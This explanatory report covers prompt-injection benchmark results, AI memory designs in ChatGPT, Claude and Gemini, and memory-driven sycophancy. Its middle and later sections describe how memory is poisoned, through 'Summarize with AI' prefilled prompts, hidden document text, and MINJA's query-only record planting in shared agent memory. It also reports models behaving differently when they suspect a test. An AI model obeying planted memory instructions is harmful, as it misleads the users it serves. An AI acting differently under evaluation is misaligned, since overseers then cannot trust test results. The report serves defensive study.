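Gray Swan, a security company, built its benchmark with British and American government institutes and with model developers. It collected attacks from public competitions and kept about 1,800 that worked across several models. An attack counts as successful if it leads to serious harm such as data theft, deleted files or an unauthorised payment. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often text on a page can make a model cite that page or recommend a particular taxi firm. Those requests look harmless, so a model might resist them less.

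The three Gray Swan scores are hard to compare because the test set-ups differed. OpenAI tested a version with safeguards, while Anthropic switched off its injection safeguards but left its general classifiers on. Gray Swan tested the public versions of other companies' models, which may or may not have had extra protection. Most of those models scored between 24 and 53 percent within 15 attempts, so Fable 5.1's lead over them is probably real, even if its exact size is uncertain.

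The coding rows come from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 scenarios it was then tested on. An earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.3 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1 without probes, and the stronger version succeeded in 56.9 percent against the same model. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and would risk detection with each attempt. A fixed list of old attacks has the opposite weakness, because a model can do well on it and still fail against a new attack.

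The probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters but protected only two more scenarios out of 40. They would help a great deal against someone who tries once but do very little to stop someone who can try 200 times.

When a classifier detects possible cybersecurity content, Anthropic passes the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64 percent of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8, and none worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining ones may have been easier to resist. The 56.9 percent figure fairly describes the product without probes, but neither it nor the zero success rate measures Fable 5.1 alone.

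Such figures quickly become outdated. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, in which no coding attack worked in 200 attempts. By September, the stronger version of Shade could break a later model, Claude Opus 5, in all 40 coding scenarios. When models controlled a computer through its graphical interface, however, attacks became less successful. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt, rising by the 200th to 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14 percent, after 200 attempts.

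The zero result for browsing is encouraging, but 110 scenarios can't rule out rare failures. If they were a random sample of similar situations, up to about 2.7 percent of those situations could still be vulnerable, at the 95 percent confidence level. Anthropic also developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode.

### Models that suspect a test

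Applying these figures to real use assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. *WARP*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Li, Chew and colleagues, examined this assumption with six leading models and four published prompt injection benchmarks. When asked what a recorded task was for, the models classified more than half of the tasks on every benchmark as tests. On three of the benchmarks, models also mentioned the possibility of a test without being asked.

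The researchers then told the models explicitly that they were being evaluated. This lowered the attack success rate on the DoomArena benchmark by 10.9 percentage points. Adding an unrelated message of the same length did not lower it, so the extra text alone can't explain the drop.

The comparison probably understates the difference between a model that suspects a test and one that doesn't, because many models were suspicious before they got the message. Suppose models already suspected a test in half of the DoomArena runs, and the message made them suspect one in every run. If the overall DoomArena success rate of 22.3 percent was also the rate before the message, the rate for suspicious models would be 22.3 − 10.9 = 11.4 percent. For the two halves to average 22.3 percent, the rate for unsuspecting models would have to be 33.2 percent. This is only an illustration, since a model that calls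 a task a test when asked may not have considered the question while doing the task.

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of 50 more realistic browser tasks, on which attacks against the same six models succeeded 80.7 percent of the time. The models were less likely to recognise these tasks as tests than versions that hadn't been rewritten for realism. But the researchers also designed the attacks to be challenging and adaptive, so realism alone can't explain the difference between 80.7 and 22.3 percent.

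The rates published in the system cards are therefore probably too low for the particular attacks tested. Adding 10.9 points would not correct them, because that effect comes from one benchmark and a different set of models. If suspicion halved Fable 5.1's score on the Gray Swan benchmark, as it roughly did on DoomArena, the corrected rate would be 2 percent instead of 1.0 percent, still well below the other companies' results. Closer rankings are less certain. The difference between GPT-6 Astra's 8.5 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2 percent could disappear if one of them recognises tests more often than the other.

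Newer models may recognise tests more often than older ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 percent of its alignment audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2), up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The audits cover behaviour in general rather than prompt injection, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour. Running each injection test with and without an explicit statement that it is a test, as Li and colleagues did, would provide part of that estimate.

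## How a user's earlier conversations return as memory

Text from a conversation that ended weeks ago can also affect a model's answer. If Ana tells her assistant in December that Alder Bridge is closed, it may route her around the bridge in January when she starts a new chat and asks only for directions to the hospital.

### From one chat to the next

Four steps carry the remark across:

1. **Writing.** During the first chat or after it, software turns part of the conversation into a note, such as "Ana avoids Alder Bridge because it is closed".
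2. **Storing.** The application saves the note in her account, outside the model.
3. **Selecting.** When Ana starts a new chat, software chooses which notes to use.
4. **Inserting.** The application adds those notes to the context, often in the system prompt, and the model answers.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express this as two equations:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

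M is the set of notes before the first chat, and U is what the user sends, including any attached document. W writes new notes, which the symbol ∪ adds to the old ones to give M′. In a later chat the user sends U′, R selects notes from M′, and the model G produces the answer y. The weights θ are inside G, and neither equation changes them. (Real systems also edit and delete notes, which the first equation leaves out.)

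Writing and selecting notes can each change what information from an earlier conversation reaches the answer. The model itself may write the notes using a memory tool, or a separate program may write them after reading the conversation. Either can lose details, for example by shortening "closed until March 1" to "closed". The system may then insert every note into the prompt, insert only the notes closest in meaning to the new question, or have a second model choose.

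Memory entries can be personal. Columbia Journalism Review describes an analysis of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people. The entries included users' goals, intentions and beliefs as well as facts, and 28 percent contained information that European Union law classes as sensitive.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such notes by placing them in the system prompts of 18 models without changing any weights. Swapping the notes between test cases made irrelevant memories distort answers 2 to 12 times less often, and removing the notes made the models much less likely to agree unduly with users. The effect therefore depends on the notes in the context. Deleting a note ends its effect if no copy of the information remains, but finding every copy is hard in commercial products.

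### ChatGPT's three designs

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, kept a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and usually only after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The entries then stayed unchanged, so many became outdated.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming. It goes through many past chats and builds a picture of the user, so it can pick up details that the user never asked ChatGPT to remember. For the next year dreaming supplemented the saved list because it wasn't good enough to replace the list.

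OpenAI began releasing a new version of ChatGPT's memory to paying users in the United States on June 4, 2026 (Bonifacic, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, 2026). It uses a process called dreaming and revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of the previous amount, which made it practical to offer them the feature.

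This could correct the old note that led ChatGPT to keep sending Ana the long way round after the bridge had reopened. If ChatGPT had remembered the reopening date, it could change "closed until March 1" to "reopened on March 1" once that date had passed. But the date alone doesn't show whether the council kept to its schedule. If the work overran, the revised memory would list the bridge as open while it was still closed.

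OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows preferences (such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian), and answers correctly when the passage of time matters. According to razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*, the new version raised OpenAI's score for recall from 67.9 to 82.8 percent, for preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 percent, and for staying current from 52.2 to 75.1 percent. ChatGPT still failed about a quarter of the tests that depended on time. The tests also mostly reward ChatGPT for using a memory, so they would not measure how often it brings one into a conversation where it doesn't belong.

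### What deletion leaves behind

ChatGPT stores a saved memory separately from the chat it came from, so deleting the chat can leave the memory in place. If a user deletes the memory but keeps the chat, ChatGPT can still find the same information in the chat history. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* therefore tells users to delete both. OpenAI's main help page lists other places to check, including archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

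| Action in ChatGPT | What it does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | Removes the conversation | A saved memory made from it |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that entry | The original chat and other mentions |
| Choose "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to the information less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Turn off references to chat history | Schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | Saved memories and the chats themselves |
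| Turn off memory | Stops ordinary personalization | Past chats, which can supply new memories if the user turns it on again |

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" setting changes how the model behaves without deleting the source of the information. OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT will refer to the information less often, so the information may still influence answers.

Users can't fully check what ChatGPT remembers or what influenced an answer. The page that summarizes its memories omits some details, and the list of sources below an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Deletions can also take time to spread through OpenAI's systems, so a user who tests ChatGPT right after a deletion might wrongly conclude that it failed.

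A better check is a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option, which the user has to select before starting. It neither uses existing memories nor creates new ones, apart from limited safety uses in rare, high-risk situations. If ChatGPT stops avoiding Alder Bridge there, a memory was the likely cause. (OpenAI may also train models on remembered information if the user's settings allow it, but that is a different route.)

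### Claude and Gemini

Claude and Gemini also carry information between chats as text. According to *PersistBench*, ChatGPT can write memories after each turn, whereas Claude writes them at the end of a session. According to *Hidden in Memory*, ChatGPT inserts every stored memory, while Claude's method resembles having a language model summarize conversations and select what is relevant. The paper classes all three products as systems in which the model can write memories itself. Gemini can also draw on a user's web search history, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025).

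These are outsiders' descriptions, based partly on system prompts that people extracted from the products and partly on company announcements from 2024 and 2025. They predate ChatGPT's June 2026 redesign, so the differences in timing and selection may have changed.

### Memory and agreement

Information from a user's earlier conversations helps a model with tasks such as suggesting recipes to a vegetarian. But information about the user's beliefs can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user when it should not.

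Jain and colleagues tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong.

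Each model answered without context, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. The table gives the sycophancy rate without context (in percent) and the estimated change (in percentage points).

| Model | No context | Full chat history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
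| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | No significant change | No significant change |

For the top three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole history. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may account for some of the difference. Length also matters, since sycophancy rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama even when the researchers filled the context with unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student.

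The researchers also had the students rate political explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the chat history brought the explanations closer to a student's views only when the model could accurately infer those views from the history.

The study used a simple memory system because the companies don't expose their own through the interfaces that researchers use. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, came closer to commercial practice by testing three memory products that developers can add to their applications: Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality, then asked a related question with a known answer. They measured how often a model switched from the correct answer, which it had given without any context, to the answer the misconception favoured.

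On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7 percent of the time when it received the full conversation, compared with 18.1 percent with Zep's memories, 34.3 percent with MemOS's and 41.2 percent with Mem0's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6 percent with the full conversation to 40.2 percent with Mem0's memories. Chance can't explain this, since GPT-5.2 switched only 1.0 percent of the time when the researchers repeated the question without context. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.1 percent with the full conversation to at most 3.7 percent with memories.

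Mem0 supplied an average of only 47 tokens on the moral questions, but they misled the model far more than the conversation they came from. Bensal and colleagues think this is because the step that writes the memory keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's objection. If Ben claims that the council will never reopen Alder Bridge and his assistant corrects him, the stored note might record only Ben's claim.

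Their other experiments support this explanation. Making the assistant object more strongly to the misconception barely changed sycophancy with Mem0, where the rate on moral questions went from 43.7 to 42.1 percent. When the user then conceded the point, the rate fell to 6.9 percent. Mem0 therefore seems to have stored the user's retraction but not the assistant's correction. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or a summary of the whole exchange, also reduced sycophancy.

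The full conversation contained the same moral views as the note in memory but had much less effect. The note's greater effect therefore can't be explained entirely by a model treating those views as a request to apply them, though it might reasonably do so. Memory also helped when the user was right. On moral questions that a model had first answered wrongly, accurate memories led it to the right answer 72 to 87 percent of the time.

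### Memories that don't belong

A memory can also affect a conversation on a different subject. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires. *PersistBench* tests how well models make part of this choice, using 200 questions for which some stored memories are irrelevant, 200 for which the user's beliefs should not affect the answer, and 100 for which the model needs a memory to answer well.

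The median model failed on 53 percent of the questions with irrelevant notes and on 97.8 percent of those that tested sycophancy. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if even one of three replies was bad. If replies failed independently and at the same rate on every question, 22 percent of individual replies would be bad in the first case and 72 percent in the second.

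The comparison between models is more informative, because they all faced the same questions:

- **GPT-5.2** let irrelevant notes distort 4 percent of its answers, but failed to make full use of helpful notes in 23 percent of the cases that called for them.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** failed on 18 percent of the questions with irrelevant notes and only 2 percent of those that needed a memory.
- **Gemini 3 Pro** failed on 59.5 percent and 4 percent.

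Stricter selection reduces some failures but increases others. In one test, the researchers inserted only notes whose meaning closely matched the question. At the strictest setting, irrelevant notes stopped distorting answers and sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 percent. But the models then failed on 97 percent of the questions that needed a memory, up from 20 percent, because the filter had also removed useful notes. The effects were smaller when a second model chose the notes. Failures from irrelevant notes fell from 50 to 31 percent, failures to use helpful ones rose from 19 to 27 percent, and sycophancy hardly changed.

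### "Summarize with AI" links

All of these problems can arise from what users honestly say about themselves. Companies have also tried to put their own text into users' saved memories.

In February 2026 Microsoft described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page and an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. If the taxi firm near Alder Bridge put such a button on its website, Ana might get her summary without noticing that her assistant had also saved a recommendation for the firm.

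The model receives this request as a message from Ana, so its training to give users' messages priority over web pages offers little protection. The firm's text first reaches the model as typed input, then returns as memory in later conversations.

Microsoft researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained whole passages of advertising. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that generate such links. The tools' makers market them as a way to build "presence in AI memory".

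The study is good evidence that ordinary companies want to influence AI memory, but it can't show how often they succeed. It counted attempts, without measuring how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or how often a saved instruction changed later advice. Microsoft's story of an executive who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider is invented. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks no longer work on its own assistant, Copilot.

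### From a planted document to later advice

*Hidden in Memory* measures what happens after an attempt to plant a false memory about a user in an assistant. The researchers hid text in documents such as news articles and code to make the assistant save the memory, and used an automated search to refine the wording.

GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8 percent of cases when it concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2 percent. When the memory was meant to change how an agent acts, such as where it uploads files, the rates were 91.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 6.5 percent for Claude. The refined wording made a large difference, since an older attack that put the false memory in a made-up user review worked on GPT-5.5 less than 5 percent of the time and never on Claude.

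The team then tested the false memories in new conversations. A separate model selected the planted memory for 90 to 95 percent of questions on a related subject and 3 to 8 percent of unrelated ones. With the memory in the context, the six models followed it in 42 to 85 percent of related conversations and at most 6 percent of unrelated ones. A planted preference for a taxi firm would therefore mostly affect answers to Ana's questions about transport, where she would have little reason to find the recommendation odd.

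The attack succeeded in 41 to 74 percent of related conversations, counting failures at every step. For agents doing related tasks, the range was 3 to 66 percent.

The researchers also tried some attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the attack can work on real products, but 96 percent isn't a general success rate because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their tests. They also checked only whether the assistants saved the memories.

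A system prompt with optimized warnings reduced GPT-5.5's rate of saving false preferences and beliefs to 1.2 percent, but the rate rose to 15.2 percent once the attackers adapted to the warnings. For Kimi K2.6, the rate rose from 6.2 to 64.6 percent after the attackers adapted.

### How long a planted memory lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted memories through long series of tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna did office work, banking, travel planning or messaging. Each task began with a fresh context, and one of five open memory systems carried information between tasks. The researchers added only one malicious instruction, to a single tool result in the first task, then counted how many later tasks included the behaviour the attacker wanted.

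The table gives that share in percent. "Refined" means another model rewrote the instruction to work better with the particular memory system. In the last column, the agent switched between all four kinds of work, and its memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations.

| Memory system | Original instruction | Refined instruction | After a long ordinary history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0 | 44.0 | 4.7 |
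| Graphiti | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 15.3 | 46.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 20.4 | 29.8 | 5.3 |

Four of the systems stored at least part of the instruction in almost every run, and Mem0 stored it in 61 percent of runs with the original wording. The systems differed more in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti retrieved it for a third of later tasks and A-MEM for 90 percent.

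In the mixed series without earlier history, which ran to as many as 60 tasks, the planted text's effect weakened in four systems as more tasks followed. With Letta, it still affected about 15 percent of tasks that came more than 30 tasks later, probably because Letta always keeps some core notes in the context. With the long history, however, Letta retrieved the planted text for 8 percent of later tasks instead of 56 percent, and the agent never acted on it.

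Ordinary memories thus compete with planted ones, and an assistant that someone has used for months may be harder to influence than these short experiments suggest. An attack that rarely succeeds on any single task can still succeed at least once over many tasks. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 5.3 percent of later tasks after the long history, but it did so at least once in 45 percent of runs.

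Other experiments found less protection from a large store. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark that tested Mem0 and another system, MemGPT, measured a corruption rate of 39 to 44 percent with 500 stored records. Accuracy without any attack also fell as the store grew, so a full memory makes useful notes harder to find along with harmful ones. A separate attack paper, also called *MemPoison* (2026), planted a memory and then ran 10 to 40 harmless dialogues. The memory stayed effective while the software merged, updated and discarded entries. The planted memory was worded to look important and unlike other notes, which made the software less likely to drop or overwrite it.

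These experiments all use open memory systems and measure duration in tasks, dialogues or stored records. We can't infer from them how many weeks a planted memory would last in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Planted text can also spread within one user's memory. If an agent follows a false instruction to forward invoices, the software may save a record of that task, which looks like evidence that the user wants invoices forwarded. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. With refined instructions, 0.6 to 17.5 percent of the later tasks that retrieved planted content got it only from entries the software had created or rewritten afterwards. Deleting the original memory would not have prevented those retrievals.

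## Whether one person's conversation can reach another person's answer

If Ben tells an assistant in a private chat that the council will never reopen Alder Bridge, his message should not affect the answers Ana gets from her own account. The application builds her context from her own messages and notes, and whatever her assistant retrieves.

His words can still reach her if their accounts have something in common, such as an office assistant's memory or the public web. (A company could also train a later model on his chat, but that is a separate route.)

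### Trying to correct a chatbot for everyone

The University of Copenhagen (2023) described a test with health questions in which ChatGPT apologised when a user rejected its answer, even if the user's argument was garbled or irrelevant. When the user asked again in the same conversation, ChatGPT often gave the "corrected" answer. Because the correction was still in the context, the change is not evidence of what other users would get, although people who correct a chatbot can easily get the impression that they have taught it something.

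*The Impact of Mass Corrections on GPT-5* describes how Luxeo, a search-marketing firm, tried to change ChatGPT's answers for all users in August 2025. The firm sent more than 250 false corrections from five accounts with memory switched off. ChatGPT normally said that Johan Vaaler invented the paperclip in 1899 and that the eraser dates from 1770. The firm told it that Samuel Fay invented the paperclip in 1905 and that the eraser dates from 1800. It then checked the answers after 1, 7 and 14 days, in old and new chats, with and without logging in. After 14 days, ChatGPT gave the original answers in every check.

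The firm's table doesn't clearly support that conclusion. It shows some kind of change in 32 percent of the long-term checks, but also in 27 percent of the checks before any corrections, and the differences between the stages weren't statistically significant. The paperclip question was also a poor choice. Historians doubt the Vaaler story, and Fay really did patent an early paperclip in 1867, so ChatGPT might mention him even without the corrections.

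*Do LLMs Retain or “Leak” Retrieved Knowledge* (Bhan, 2026) tested six assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, on facts they were very unlikely to know already. Bhan, who runs Search Atlas, another search-marketing company, wrote 30 questions about matters such as internal project names and the name of Bhan's octopus. The assistants answered none of them correctly. Bhan then gave them the answers and asked the questions again, and still none of the 180 responses was correct.

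Bhan doesn't mention using a second account, but a change to the weights would have affected every account, including the first. Bhan presumably repeated the questions in new chats, since an assistant with the answers still in its context would have repeated at least some of them. But with only 30 questions per assistant, a score of zero is compatible with a true recall rate of up to about 9.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level and assuming the questions are independent.

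The same study tested whether models keep what they find on the web. Bhan asked versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini 16 questions about the mass shooting at Bondi Beach on December 14, 2025, which happened after their training data ended. The models got most of the answers right with web search on. When Bhan switched search off again, the only correct answers were ones that a model had also given before it searched. One of these was the state, New South Wales, which a model could guess.

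In *Knowledge Retention and Leakage in LLMs*, Bhan later added five questions about the European indoor athletics championships of March 2025. More than nine months after the event, OpenAI's model and Gemini got most of them wrong without search and all of them right with it. Millions of people had used these products in the meantime, and some had surely asked about the championships.

These are small tests by companies that sell help with appearing in AI answers. Finding that one person's conversation can affect another person's answer would arguably have been better for their business, so their failure to find this is believable. The way the systems are built is a stronger reason to expect conversations to be isolated from each other.

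### Agents with a common memory

Isolation ends when two accounts read from the same store. In the notation for memory used earlier, M is a set of notes, W writes to it and R selects from it. If Ben's chat writes to the store and Ana's assistant reads from it, then

M′ = M ∪ W(U_Ben, M)

y_Ana = G(U_Ana, R(U_Ana, M′))

Ben's text U_Ben now influences Ana's answer whenever R selects a note that came from it, even if nobody intends it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital agent that several people use to query a database. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition and applies it when a colleague asks the same question but means the calendar year, so it answers 2 instead of 0.

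The researchers tested 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. Some changed the meaning of a word, some changed how the agent processed numbers, for instance by rounding costs, and some changed its whole procedure. The agent ran on GPT-4o and worked with two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, or in a simulated Slack workspace. For each convention, they chose up to three related tasks that the agent had solved without it, and ran each task three times with the convention in the shared store.

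The table shows the percentage of runs in which the convention changed another user's result. For the last column, a language model first rewrote each record to remove personal preferences and local definitions.

| Setting | Records stored as they were | Records cleaned first |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 60 | 41 |
| eICU | 71 | 33 |
| Slack | 57 | 6 |

The rates in the middle column are high partly because the researchers wrote conventions that would cause errors and paired them with tasks on similar subjects. In an ordinary office, most stored notes would be unrelated to a colleague's next question. But the experiment shows that a model often fails to distinguish a private convention from a general rule when both are stored in the same memory.

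Cleaning worked well in Slack because the shared store held only conversation. The hospital agent also stored code it had written, and cleaning changed only the text around that code. If the code rounded costs to the nearest whole number, the agent copied the rounding too. Conventions that shaped a whole program were hardest to remove. Cleaning reduced their effect only from 44 to 41 percent on MIMIC-III and from 64 to 50 percent on eICU.

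Many of these errors would be hard to notice. On eICU, 98 percent of the failures without cleaning were wrong answers, and in the other 2 percent the agent gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, whose tables are more complicated, the altered code broke more often, and 41 percent of failures produced no answer, in which case the user can at least tell that something has gone wrong.

Companies have good reasons to share memory between users anyway. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shares procedures between users but keeps each user's preferences separate. For example, Ana's assistant could learn from Ben's how to fill in the council's form for travel costs, then look up Ana's bank details to complete it.

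In a test of web navigation with 20 simulated users, shared procedures raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with using only each user's own memory. The gain was largest when users had no experience with the website. It disappeared for one assignment of tasks in which users' own histories already covered almost all the sites. Sharing also spread bad experience. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own earlier attempts, success fell by 5.9 points with shared memory, compared with 1.5 points for users who had only their own memory.

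The team also gave agents other users' preferences as labelled hints. All four models scored lower on a coding test with these hints than without them, by 1.3 to 7.6 points. The system identified the current user and the user each preference came from, and instructed the agents not to apply anyone else's preferences, but in some of the failed outputs they did so anyway.

### Planting records through ordinary questions

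An attacker can exploit the same weakness. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack for someone who can chat with an agent but can't edit its memory. The tested agents save their past reasoning and retrieve similar cases as examples for new questions.

In the medical version, the attacker asks ordinary questions about one patient but adds a false remark that this patient's data is now in a second patient's file. The agent follows the remark and saves its reasoning. Over several rounds the attacker shortens the remark, until the agent looks up the second patient without it and saves a record that looks like a normal question. When another user later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records, imitates them and looks up the second patient instead.

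Across three kinds of agent, 98.2 percent of attempts to plant a record succeeded. Later questions about the chosen patient, drug, product or term triggered the planted reasoning 76.8 percent of the time on average. This rate ranged from 57 percent for patient records to 99 percent for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated hospital and shopping questions barely changed, so the agent's other users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

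These results depend on all users sharing one memory bank. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that such designs are common. They cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example and describe it as letting users share their saved memories. That looks like a mistake, because the setting lets OpenAI use conversations for training and doesn't give one user access to another's memories. MINJA is therefore not evidence that a stranger can plant a memory in an ordinary ChatGPT account.

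The memory banks were also small. They started with four records or none, and the tests used 10 to 15 attack questions and 30 to 50 harmless ones. Raising the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III from 69 percent to 31 percent, but the rate stayed above 80 percent on eICU and in the shopping test. A busier system therefore offers some protection in some cases.

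Screening the questions didn't solve the problem either. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any that might be risky. On MIMIC-III, it caught 123 of 135 attack questions but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. For the shopping agent, it flagged no harmless questions but caught only 53 of 135 attacks.

Agents that talk to one another can spread harmful text even without a shared memory store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which such an attack spread through up to a million agents as they chatted in random pairs. Few assistants now communicate with that many others, but agents that exchange messages for their users would be open to the same kind of attack on a smaller scale.

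### Checking who owns a note

A system can keep all users' notes in one database without revealing one user's notes to another. The same survey reports an experiment with invented users in which answers disclosed other people's information because the system searched everyone's notes for relevant ones. Three measures each prevented this: giving every user a separate store, searching only the current user's notes, and checking who owned each note before adding it to the context.

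All three are ordinary software, so they can have bugs. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service with numbered levels of trust. An agent was supposed to need level 2 to read another group's notes in the same organisation. But an agent at level 1 could read such a note if it had the note's identification number, because the software checked only that the agent belonged to the organisation. The developers fixed this on May 31, 2026, and 36 repeat attempts then failed.

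A private fact can move from one user to another in several steps. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) proposes a test that tracks these steps. Researchers hide private facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-finished loan application, then record whether the agent opens the file, whether the fact reaches the program that writes memories, and whether it ends up in the user's own memory store or someone else's. Because people disagree about what is private, the test bases each simulated user's privacy preferences on answers to a real survey.

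### Sharing a server

Ana and Ben don't share a memory in an ordinary consumer product, but the same computers may process their requests. Companies use two techniques to reduce the cost of processing requests, and both involve other people's requests.

The first is prompt caching. Before a model can answer, the server must compute a key and a value for every token of the context in every layer. Many requests start with the same text, such as a company's system prompt, so the server can keep the keys and values for that text and reuse them when another request starts with exactly the same tokens.

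Reusing cached keys and values doesn't bring Ben's words into Ana's answer. In a standard language model, a token's key and value depend only on the weights, that token and the tokens before it. If Ana's request starts with the same system prompt as Ben's, recomputing the keys and values for that prompt would give the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences. Ben's question comes after the shared opening, so the server doesn't reuse that part. If a provider shared its cache between accounts, an unusually fast reply could reveal that somebody had recently sent the same opening, but the answer itself wouldn't contain that information.

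The second technique is batching, in which the server processes several people's requests together. Other users can then affect the wording of an answer, because computers round numbers as they add them and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

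Real servers keep more digits, but they also perform vast numbers of additions. The way they group these additions can depend on the number of requests they are processing at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason the same prompt can get different answers even when random token selection is switched off.

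The lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, and the software always picked the highest-scoring token, so every answer should have been the same. The lab got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Since each new token depends on the earlier ones, answers that differ by one token can diverge further.

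The lab then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were the same. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the model and the prompt hadn't changed. The fix makes the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fixed software and 26 seconds with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, added a similar mode.

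Caching can also change the rounding. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the server adds up contributions from 128 tokens in four blocks of 32. If 80 of the tokens are already in the cache and the software handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. The sum then has five parts instead of four, so its last digits may differ.

### Influence without information

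Batching lets Ben's request influence Ana's answer, but it doesn't let his information reach her. If b describes the batch, including how many requests it contains and how long they are, then the distribution of Ana's answers is

p(y | c, b; θ)

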